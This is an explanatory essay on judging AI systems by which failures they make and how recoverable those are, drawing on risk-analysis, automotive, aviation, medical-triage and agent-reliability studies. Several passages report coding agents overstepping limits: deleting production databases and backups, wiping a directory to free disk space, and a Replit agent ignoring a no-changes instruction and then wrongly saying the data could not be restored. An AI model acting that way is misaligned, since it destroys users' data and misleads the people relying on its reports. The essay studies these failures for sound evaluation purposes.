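# Judging AI systems by which situations they fail on, not only how often

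## What does an accuracy figure leave out?

People who evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually summarize its performance by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, counting every case equally. This figure shows how often the system fails, but not which cases it fails on or how much harm each failure does. Both matter when developers, customers and governments judge whether a system is fit for a given use (its deployment readiness) and whether a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could let the model, or someone using it, cause severe harm.

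An accuracy figure leaves out how much harm each failure does. Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 requests. System A fails on 500, and each failure does 1 unit of harm, such as an hour of staff time spent fixing it. System B fails on only 100. Ninety-five of those failures also do 1 unit of harm each, but the other five are irreversible and do 1,000 units each. B is more accurate, at 99% against A's 95%, but its failures do 5,095 units of harm in total (95 + 5 × 1,000), about ten times A's 500.

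The figure of 1,000 need not be exact, because B loses more than A whenever an irreversible failure loses more than 81 units (95 + 5 × 81 = 500). But someone has to examine the failures one by one, because B's accuracy would still be 99% if all 100 of its failures had lost only 1 unit each. Its total loss would then be one-fifth of A's instead of about ten times as large.

In one small test, accuracy and the recognition of emergencies moved in opposite directions between some versions of the same chatbot. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases and asked how urgently each person needed care, on a four-level scale from routine to emergency. Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points while the share of emergencies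 recognised fell by 3.6 points. Between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell by 5.4 points while recognition of emergencies rose by 7.1. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would not have known that recognition of emergencies had moved the other way. However, there were only 28 emergency cases per chatbot, so these shifts in recognition amount to one case and two cases. They are no basis for ranking the models, and the two measures did not diverge as clearly in the other two model families that the researchers compared.

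### Frequency, severity and recoverability

A system fails when it does not do what its task requires. The frequency of a failure is how often it happens, and its severity is how much harm it does if nothing corrects it. A failure is recoverable if the system, a user or a safeguard can undo it before it causes lasting harm, and catastrophic if the harm is very large and nobody can undo it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a Princeton study of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. It points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file.

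How often a failure happens and how much harm it does vary independently, as medical triage shows. Of the 786 wrong answers that Weilnhammer and colleagues counted, 763 recommended faster care than the case called for. This failure occurred in nearly half of all trials, but it is recoverable because someone with a mild problem makes an unnecessary appointment and a clinician sorts it out. The other 23 answers missed emergencies, a rare and potentially catastrophic failure that occurred in 5.5% of the emergency trials and 1.4% of all trials. In each, the chatbot advised care within 24 to 48 hours, which may be too late for a person in immediate danger. An even rarer failure occurred in nine trials, when the chatbot gave a valid answer but the researchers' software failed to extract it. That failure was entirely recoverable, because the researchers could read the answers in the saved text.

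A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool, may have found a failure that is both common and catastrophic. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool advised too little urgency in more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. But that rate is in doubt. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it rests on four written cases, each in 16 variants. They ran the basic version of those four cases through six other models, though not ChatGPT Health itself. These models under-rated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original multiple-choice format and in 50% of free-text answers. In every free-text miss, the model advised seeking care the same day.

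Whether a failure is recoverable depends on the system's surroundings as well as on the system. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the setup more than the model, because the backups sat on the same volume as the live data and the hosting company's interface let one command erase both without confirmation. The host later helped to restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). With a backup stored elsewhere,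 the same mistake would have done much less damage.

An agent may also fail to use a remedy that exists. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary test tasks. The researchers restored the software to its exact state just after each error and, before testing any model, checked whether a fix was possible. For 57 errors they carried out a working fix themselves, for 15 they proved from the software's code that none existed, and for the other 57 they could not tell. They had selected these errors for study, so the proportions do not describe agents' errors in general. Twelve models then continued from the restored states. The best model completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with repair guidance.

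In AppWorld, one of the three test environments, agents operate simulated everyday apps. There, 84 of the resumed runs passed the task's own grading, so an accuracy figure would count all 84 as successes. But in 40 of those runs the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment, was still there.

### Why failure points opposite ways in the two judgments

When people rely on a system to do a job, its failures can cause harm, so evaluators testing whether it is ready to deploy look for failures. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give the model a harmful task in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a simulated network, and hope it fails. Failure is then evidence of safety, though sometimes weak evidence, and even a rare success is bad news because it shows that the model has the ability.

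One test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That success rate would be too low for a product meant to run unattended, but it was enough for AISI to conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so a reader given only that average would think the attack stalls about two-thirds of the way through.

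An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. That was true in the test because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. On a well-guarded network, a failed attempt might expose the attacker, and AISI did not claim that the model could succeed there.

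The same model failed a second simulation, an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was incapable of attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-network part. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview did complete both simulations, and finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. By December 2026, AISI was testing models on harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models named in the title solved it in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

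So an average can mislead in both judgments, and in both examples here it is falsely reassuring. The 99% success rate hides System B's five disasters, and the average of 22 steps hides Mythos Preview's three takeovers.

### Risk as three questions

Nuclear safety engineers faced this problem well before AI evaluators did. Many of them adopted the definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which Paté-Cornell (2025) still builds on. Under this definition, a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and the damage it does, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

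System A's set contains one failure, which is repairable and has probability 0.05 per request and damage 1. System B's set contains two, a repairable failure (probability 0.0095, damage 1) and an irreversible one (probability 0.0005, damage 1,000). Kaplan and Garrick turn such a list into a curve by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst, so that each point gives the chance of at least that much damage. The table gives two points on each system's curve and the system's expected loss, which is the sum of each failure's probability times its damage.

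| Per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of damage of 1 unit or more | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of damage of 1,000 units or more | 0% | 0.05% |
| Expected loss | 0.05 units | 0.51 units |

The top row is 100% minus accuracy. Kaplan and Garrick describe that end of the curve as the probability of any damage at all. An accuracy figure therefore gives part of the answer to the second question, how likely failure is, with all the scenarios lumped together. It leaves out the third, what the consequences are. Whoever chose the test cases had already settled the first, what can go wrong.

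The expected loss in the bottom row reverses the ranking of A and B. But Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare, very damaging scenario with a frequent, mild one. A system that failed on 5,095 of 10,000 requests, losing 1 unit each time, would have exactly B's expected loss. It would be so obviously bad that its owner would switch it off within the hour, whereas B could run for months before the first disaster. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that no single number is enough and that the risk is the curve.

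Rabanser and colleagues cite the 1981 paper as the source of their safety score, but they use the product that the paper warns about. Their score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. Their severity weights run only from 0.25 for a mild violation to 1 for a serious one, and on that scale system B would score as safer than system A. They also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

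Kaplan and Garrick were responding to critics of an earlier reactor study, who had objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete and that the scenarios nobody has thought of are the ones to worry about. They granted the point and added a row for "other" to the list, with a probability that the analyst must estimate from whatever evidence there is. They could assign a probability to an event with no track record because they used the word to mean a degree of belief, rather than a frequency counted over repeated trials. Accuracy is a frequency in their sense, and it includes no estimate for situations nobody has thought of.

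### Why evaluators use averages anyway

A benchmark is a shared test with a fixed scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the usual statistical argument for using one, which is that the average error on a set of test cases estimates the average error on new cases. The argument is sound if the test cases are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases, and are numerous enough. The formula also allows an evaluator to weight each failure by its severity, in which case the average estimates the expected loss.

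Evaluators mostly don't weight errors by harm, for practical reasons. A program can often check whether an answer is right, but someone has to judge how much harm a wrong one would do, and judges disagree. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used two AI models to audit every run of an agent for unsafe actions, including the runs that had passed, and to record whether each action was reversible. The two models disagreed more on this audit than on any other judgment, so the paper could give only a range for how common unsafe actions were.

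Measuring accuracy also takes few test cases. With 400, an evaluator can estimate the accuracy of a system that is right 95% of the time to within about two percentage points. But System B's irreversible failures occur once in 2,000 requests, so about four in five tests of that size would contain none.

Accuracy figures can also make results easier to trust. The US defence research agency DARPA resumed funding for speech and language technology in the mid-1980s, after critics had accused the field of selling glamour. It now required a clear metric, which a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied to shared data. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) describe this as protection against "glamour and deceit". A talk abstract from the AAAS (2011), the American science society, adds that this guard against fraud also made it easier for newcomers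 to enter the field and for researchers to compare ideas quickly. A critic could reply that the practice has narrowed the field. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays the complaint that benchmarks favour whatever is quantitative and easy to interpret.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes that models' accuracies on image-recognition benchmarks do not carry over from one dataset to another, but their ranking largely does. He adds that rankings lack this stability on the many-task benchmarks now common for language models. Even a stable ranking by accuracy would still put B above A.

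Accuracy may climb until the kind of failure hardly matters. In *New Paper*, a post that introduces their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the ways they could be wrong. They estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. In the worked example, a system that lost 1,000 units with every failure would need 99.995% accuracy, which is within that range, to lose no more than system A does at 95%.

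## How can failures be graded by severity and recoverability?

Car engineers grade possible failures while designing a car, following ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. They list the ways a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which that could happen, then give each combination three ratings. Severity is the likely injury, from S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure is how often cars are in that driving situation, from E1 (very rarely) to E4 (more than a tenth of driving time). Controllability is how easily the driver or other people nearby could prevent the harm, from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

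A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D, based on their sum. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For anything lower, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a software fault makes a car brake fully on a motorway with nothing ahead of it. The car behind may hit it at high speed, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on fast roads with traffic behind them, so the exposure is E4. The driver behind has very little time to react, so the controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. They are only illustrative, and a real team would have to defend each one. If the system's brake actuator could only slow the car gently, nearly every driver behind could cope, so controllability would improve to C1 and the level would drop to B, even though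 a resulting crash could still kill someone.

This calculation does not include how often the software fault occurs. Exposure is the frequency of the driving situation, and the level determines how hard the engineers must work to make the fault rare. They rate the hazard without any safety mechanism they plan to add, so the mechanism cannot lower the level, but it becomes part of how they meet it. The rating does include what people on the road could do to avoid harm, which makes controllability a measure of recoverability. If the car has no driver, there may be nobody who can act.

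ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. If the car had braked because its camera mistook a shadow for a wall, no part would have malfunctioned. Rabanser and colleagues note that a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers failures like this, in which every component works as designed, and they consider it especially relevant to systems that learn from data.

### Aviation's severity classes

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on how often failures of each severity may occur. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, an aircraft maker sorts each possible failure condition, such as the loss of all flight displays, into a severity class. Conditions in more severe classes must be rarer.

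| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict numerical limit |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. They estimated that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the rate by 100 to set a limit for each condition. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

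From major upwards, each step in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter, so a maker may accept a major condition 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. AI researchers who include severity in a score have chosen weights that increase much less steeply, as the studies below show.

### What goes wrong when people multiply ranks

Many organizations use a shortcut called a risk matrix. They rank each failure's probability and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ranks. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized this method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Ranks show only order, so multiplying them can put a smaller risk above a larger one. In the table below, each step up in rank means a tenfold increase in probability or severity.

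| | Probability (rank) | Harm in units (rank) | Product of ranks | Expected loss in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure X | 0.01% (2) | 100 (3) | 6 | 0.01 |
| Failure Y | 0.001% (1) | 10,000 (5) | 5 | 0.1 |

A manager who ranked by the product would deal with X first, although Y's expected loss is ten times as large. Cox showed that the method does worst when frequent failures are mild and rare ones are severe, and that its rankings can then be worse than random. The psychiatric chatbots described earlier fit this pattern, since they gave hundreds of overcautious answers and missed a few emergencies.

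The objection applies only partly to ISO 26262, because its table adds the ranks. Adding works when each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The standard's exposure classes are roughly a factor of ten apart, but its injury classes have no fixed ratio between them. A crash that kills one person and one that kills forty are both S3, because any scale with a top category treats everything in it alike.

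### A safety score for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues drew on these engineering traditions to divide the reliability of agents into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase their instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety depends on how often the agent breaks rules and how bad the consequences are.

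The safety dimension has two parts:

- compliance = the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule
- harm score = 1 − the average severity weight of the tasks on which it breaks one

Each task's weight depends on its worst violation and is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. In these terms, the combined score described earlier is 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

Compliance alone treats all rules alike. Among the default rules listed in Princeton's *Methodology*, the documentation for the study's metrics, are a ban on irreversible harmful actions and a duty to respect limits on how often the agent may query a service. One breach of either makes a task non-compliant. The weights are supposed to separate the two, but the combined score can merge them again:

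| | Tasks with a violation | Severity weight | Compliance | Harm score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 20% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Agent D | 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

If C queries a service too often on one task in five and D deletes customer records on one task in twenty, a company would not consider them equally safe. They get the same score because the weights count one high-severity violation as four low-severity ones. On the FAA's slope, a violation two steps more severe would count as 10,000 of the less severe ones.

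The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging cannot hide a rare catastrophe. The score is the plain average of the other three dimensions, and they treat any decline in safety as breaking a hard constraint. If safety were a fourth equal part of the score, an agent whose safety fell from 1 to 0.95 could make up the loss by raising its consistency by 0.05, for example by keeping its costs steadier between runs.

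The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 of the 50 original airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated airline. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made about a fifth of tool calls fail.

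Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but several did noticeably worse when only the wording of the request changed.

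Safety was one of the better results. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the fewest rules, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Princeton's *Key Findings* adds that severe violations persist and that even a few could rule out deployment. But each model had only 130 runs (26 tasks repeated five times), so a severe violation that happens once in 1,000 runs would probably not have appeared.

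A language model, GPT-4o, also did the grading. It read the record of each run and scored every error from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the scores into the three weights. The conversion is more lenient than the instructions GPT-4o received. In those instructions, a score of 6 to 8 is "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion counts anything up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Errors in the instructions' "medium" range likewise count as low. Only scores above 8, the range meant for destroyed data and compromised systems, get the full weight. Using GPT-4o's own labels would have lowered the safety scores.

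A deeper problem is that GPT-4o may not be able to judge harm reliably. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, called this "a recursive problem" because the judge's reliability is unproven. The reviewer was assessing an earlier version with 14 models, but the objection still holds, and Rabanser and colleagues list the AI judge among their limitations. The reviewer also wanted guidance on choosing weights for a given use, based on whether actions are reversible, whether a person is overseeing them and how much is at stake.

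Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability from an agent the more it acts alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if someone checks its work before it takes effect, but without that check every failure reaches the customer. In the car standard's terms, the person checking the work improves controllability.

### Medical errors graded by harm

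A sounder way to grade severity is to have doctors do it before any model answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice, and compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in them, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

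The scale covers errors of omission and errors of commission. A 9 means that the doctor should take the action and that leaving it out could cause severe harm. A 1 means that the doctor should not take the action and that doing so could cause severe harm. Ratings of 2 and 8 stand for moderate harm, 3 and 7 for mild harm, and the middle of the scale for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so. A language model then matched each AI system's written advice to the rated actions. Its matches agreed with those of physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Unlike GPT-4o in the agent study, it did not have to rate harm.

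The researchers have since revised the study with tests of 2026 models. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system therefore had less potential for severe harm than no advice, which an accuracy figure could not have shown.

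Omissions are also harder for a reader to correct, so human review is a weaker safeguard against them than it sounds. A doctor may recognize a wrong drug, but to catch a missing test she has to think of the test herself. In a randomized part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help than without it, but they often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested, and they scored below many AI systems working alone.

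To rank the systems, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. Suppose a case calls for three actions, one at each level of severity, and a model omits only the most important one. It covers two-thirds of the actions but only 9/33, or 27%, of the weighted total. The same weights would separate the two agents that tied above. If a low-severity violation counts 1/24 as much as a high-severity one, agent C scores 0.992 and agent D stays at 0.95.

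The researchers tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest at which small changes barely altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but the 24 does not mean that doctors consider a severe error 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital considering one of these systems would still have to decide how much a severe error should count.

No patients were involved, so the harm rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. These choices probably raise all the rates, so the differences between systems are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

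*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance when it scored six models separately for harm from what they left out (omission) and harm from what they advised (commission). GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and only 0.09 for commission, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. A test that checked only for dangerous advice would have rated GPT-5.2 as nearly harmless. But an Opus model from Anthropic did the scoring, and Opus also had the lowest omission score of the models tested, so the ranking is somewhat suspect.

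*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a more direct successor to NOHARM, replaces the physicians with a jury of language models that grades the harm in medical answers, on the grounds that physicians' ratings are too slow to collect at scale. It also covers psychological harm, economic harm and loss of autonomy, whereas the NOHARM physicians were told to consider only medical harm to the patient. However, severity again depends on a model's judgment, which was the weak point of the agent study.

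Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows what a reader misses without such grades. The headline result was accuracy, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives as 83% on difficult simulated cases and 80% on a separate set from an emergency department. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the complex cases. The study's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), weighs accuracy against the cost of the tests ordered, which captures one kind of harm that NOHARM mostly ignores, unnecessary testing. But neither measure grades a wrong diagnosis by what it would do to the patient, and EconoTimes notes that the simulation did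 not establish patient outcomes. At 83% accuracy, 17 patients in 100 would get a wrong diagnosis, which could be fatal for some and would not change the treatment for others.

### Whether agents recover from their mistakes

These grades all describe a single error, but an agent that works through dozens of steps may make a mistake early and still have time to correct it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* measured how often agents recover in this way, using 2,518 recorded runs of software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each run, judging it by what the agent knew at that point. The researchers counted a run as recovered if the agent went on to solve the task.

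Agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of the runs that contained one. In 38.5% of those runs, they never acknowledged the mistake, according to AI models that read their later reasoning. When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught the mistake on their own only about one time in seven.

Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. Software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages helped them recover. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks, which the researchers attributed to poorer feedback from the environment. Nearly three-quarters of all the runs were computer-use tasks, so the overall figure of 30.5% would be higher if they made up a smaller share. Because feedback affects recovery, a developer can make mistakes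 more recoverable without changing the model, by giving the agent better tests.

Mistakes came in clusters. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If only the previous step mattered, a streak of wrong steps would last on average 1.7 steps in software engineering (1 ÷ 0.596) and 2.4 in computer use (1 ÷ 0.419). So agents mostly return to reasonable steps, but they build on an error they have not repaired. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct, so checking only the end of the run would not have revealed the error.

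There is a case for grading visibility as well, because a mistake that nobody notices stays in place even if it would be easy to undo. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) list 22 kinds of failure in a system of agents that carries out scientific research. They grade each one separately for its severity, what it would take to prevent a repeat, and whether the system can detect it. They judge ten of the 22 to be invisible to every agent in the system. In one robotics project, a trained robot controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, and the system recorded every attempt as completed normally. Correcting this on the first day would have taken almost no effort, but researchers who correct it after building a paper on the results lose the paper.

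Solving the task is also a narrow measure of recovery, because an agent can solve it and leave permanent damage behind. The hidden-failures study includes an agent that ran out of disk space while building software. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, and then finished the build. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. A simple keyword search missed 77% of them, so a person or another model has to read the whole run to find them.

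In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had instructed it to make no changes. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Rabanser and colleagues count the case among the failures that better testing could have caught, for instance by checking whether the agent still follows an instruction not to delete the database when the user rewords it.

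The failure was severe but recoverable, although the agent had said the data couldn't be recovered. A customer who believed it might have abandoned the data or spent weeks rebuilding it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. That change limits what an agent can destroy, but it doesn't ensure that lost data can be restored. A company can test this before any agent fails by deleting a test copy of its data and trying to restore it.

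## Can the situations a system is allowed to face be written down?

Makers of self-driving vehicles already try to write down the situations their systems are allowed to face. For each system they write an operational design domain, the conditions they designed it to work in. The usual definition of the term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. That definition covers limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

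The same standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over. The domain is unlimited only at Level 5.

A second standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives engineers a common vocabulary for describing a domain. It divides the conditions into three groups. Scenery is everything fixed in place, including road types, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions and even traffic lights, though they change. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

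ISO also distinguishes the domain a vehicle was built for from the "target operational domain", the conditions it will meet where its owner wants to use it. If a city has snowy winters and the vehicle's domain excludes snow, comparing the two shows that the city would not get service in snow. A city council buying a driverless bus service can write its requirements in the same vocabulary and compare them with what each maker offers.

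### What a vehicle does at the edge of its domain

To stay within its domain, a vehicle must keep checking that current conditions are ones the domain allows. It can easily use satellite positioning and a map to check that it is still in the permitted area, and a thermometer to check whether the road could be icy. But noticing that a police officer has started directing traffic takes much the same perception as driving does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers must extend the perception system so that it can recognize which domain it is in. The ISO standard sets no requirements for this monitoring, so a manufacturer can carefully define a domain that its vehicle cannot enforce.

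What happens next depends on the level of automation. A Level 3 system prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. If a system designed for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene, for example, the person takes the wheel and steers around it. Some vehicles brake to a controlled stop in their lane if nobody responds.

A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop where it is, pull onto the shoulder or, if it still can, drive back to its depot. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

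The minimal risk condition lets a system recover from a situation it cannot handle, usually by abandoning the trip. Some risk remains, since a car stopped in a fast lane is still in danger. Stopping safely is also a separate skill from driving, and the standard warns that a system capable of one may not be capable of the other, so evaluators have to test both. The vehicle may even have to drive briefly outside its domain to stop.

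### Sorting five situations

Here is a short domain for an imaginary driverless taxi:

- Roads: mapped streets in the city centre with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less.
- Weather and light: daylight or working street lamps, rain of up to 5 mm per hour, no snow or ice on the road.
- Traffic: cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, but no streets where a person is directing traffic by hand.

| Situation in the city centre | Where it falls | Reason |
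|---|---|---|
| At night, a pedestrian pushes a bicycle across a lit street, away from any crossing | Inside | The domain includes pedestrians and lit streets, and does not require people to use crossings |
| A child runs out from behind a parked lorry | Inside | This is hard to handle, but nothing excludes it |
| Snow begins to settle on the road | Outside | The domain excludes snow on the road |
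| A police officer waves cars through a red light | Outside | The domain excludes traffic control by hand |
| A burst pipe floods a street on a dry day | Unclear | The domain limits rain but does not mention standing water |

If the taxi hits the pedestrian with the bicycle, the failure counts against the taxi. Its maker cannot plead that the situation was unusual, because the domain covers it. (An automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.)

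If the taxi skids in the snow, the failure counts against the boundary or its enforcement, because the maker never promised that the taxi could drive on snow. The taxi may have kept driving because its sensors missed the snow, because the operator sent it out despite the forecast, or because snow settles so fast in that city that a taxi needs to stop before it starts snowing. These problems have different remedies, and training the taxi to drive better on snow may be the most expensive of them.

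Whoever wrote the domain is at fault for leaving out the flood. They could add a limit on standing water, but the taxi would then need a way to measure the water's depth, and some other omission would turn up later. They could also declare everything unlisted to be outside the domain. That would complete the written definition, but the taxi would still have to notice when it had met something unlisted. ISO accepts that no practical domain will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it wants objective boundaries and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses them.

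A domain also changes what counts as a correct response. Once snow has settled, the taxi should stop, because settled snow is outside its domain. A test that counted completed trips would mark a safe stop as a failure and a lucky drive through the snow as a success. ISO considers it important to test vehicles both inside and outside their domains, to make sure nobody can use them in situations they were not built for.

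### Can a developer improve its score by narrowing the domain?

Yes, they can be written down quite easily. Suppose the taxi has one serious failure per 1,000 hours in dry weather and 20 per 1,000 hours in rain, and that it rains a tenth of the time. In 1,000 hours of service, the maker should expect 2.9 failures (0.9 in 900 dry hours and 2 in 100 wet ones). If the maker excludes rain from the domain, the rate falls to one per 1,000 hours without any change to the software.

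A maker can have good reason to restrict the domain. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a restricted domain as a legitimate way to make a system easier to assure, and people in the city are safer if a taxi that drives badly in rain stays parked when it rains, though they lose a tenth of the service. A maker that reports its failure rate should therefore also report how much of the target domain the system covers, which here is 90% of hours.

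But the improvement depends on the taxi stopping safely when rain starts. Suppose rain catches it mid-trip 40 times during those 900 dry hours, and one in 20 of the resulting stops goes seriously wrong. That adds two failures, for a total of 2.9 in 900 hours, or 3.2 per 1,000. The taxi is now slightly more dangerous per hour than before, but a figure based only on driving within the domain would still show one failure per 1,000 hours. An evaluator can catch the additional failures by counting every exit from the domain and checking how it ended.

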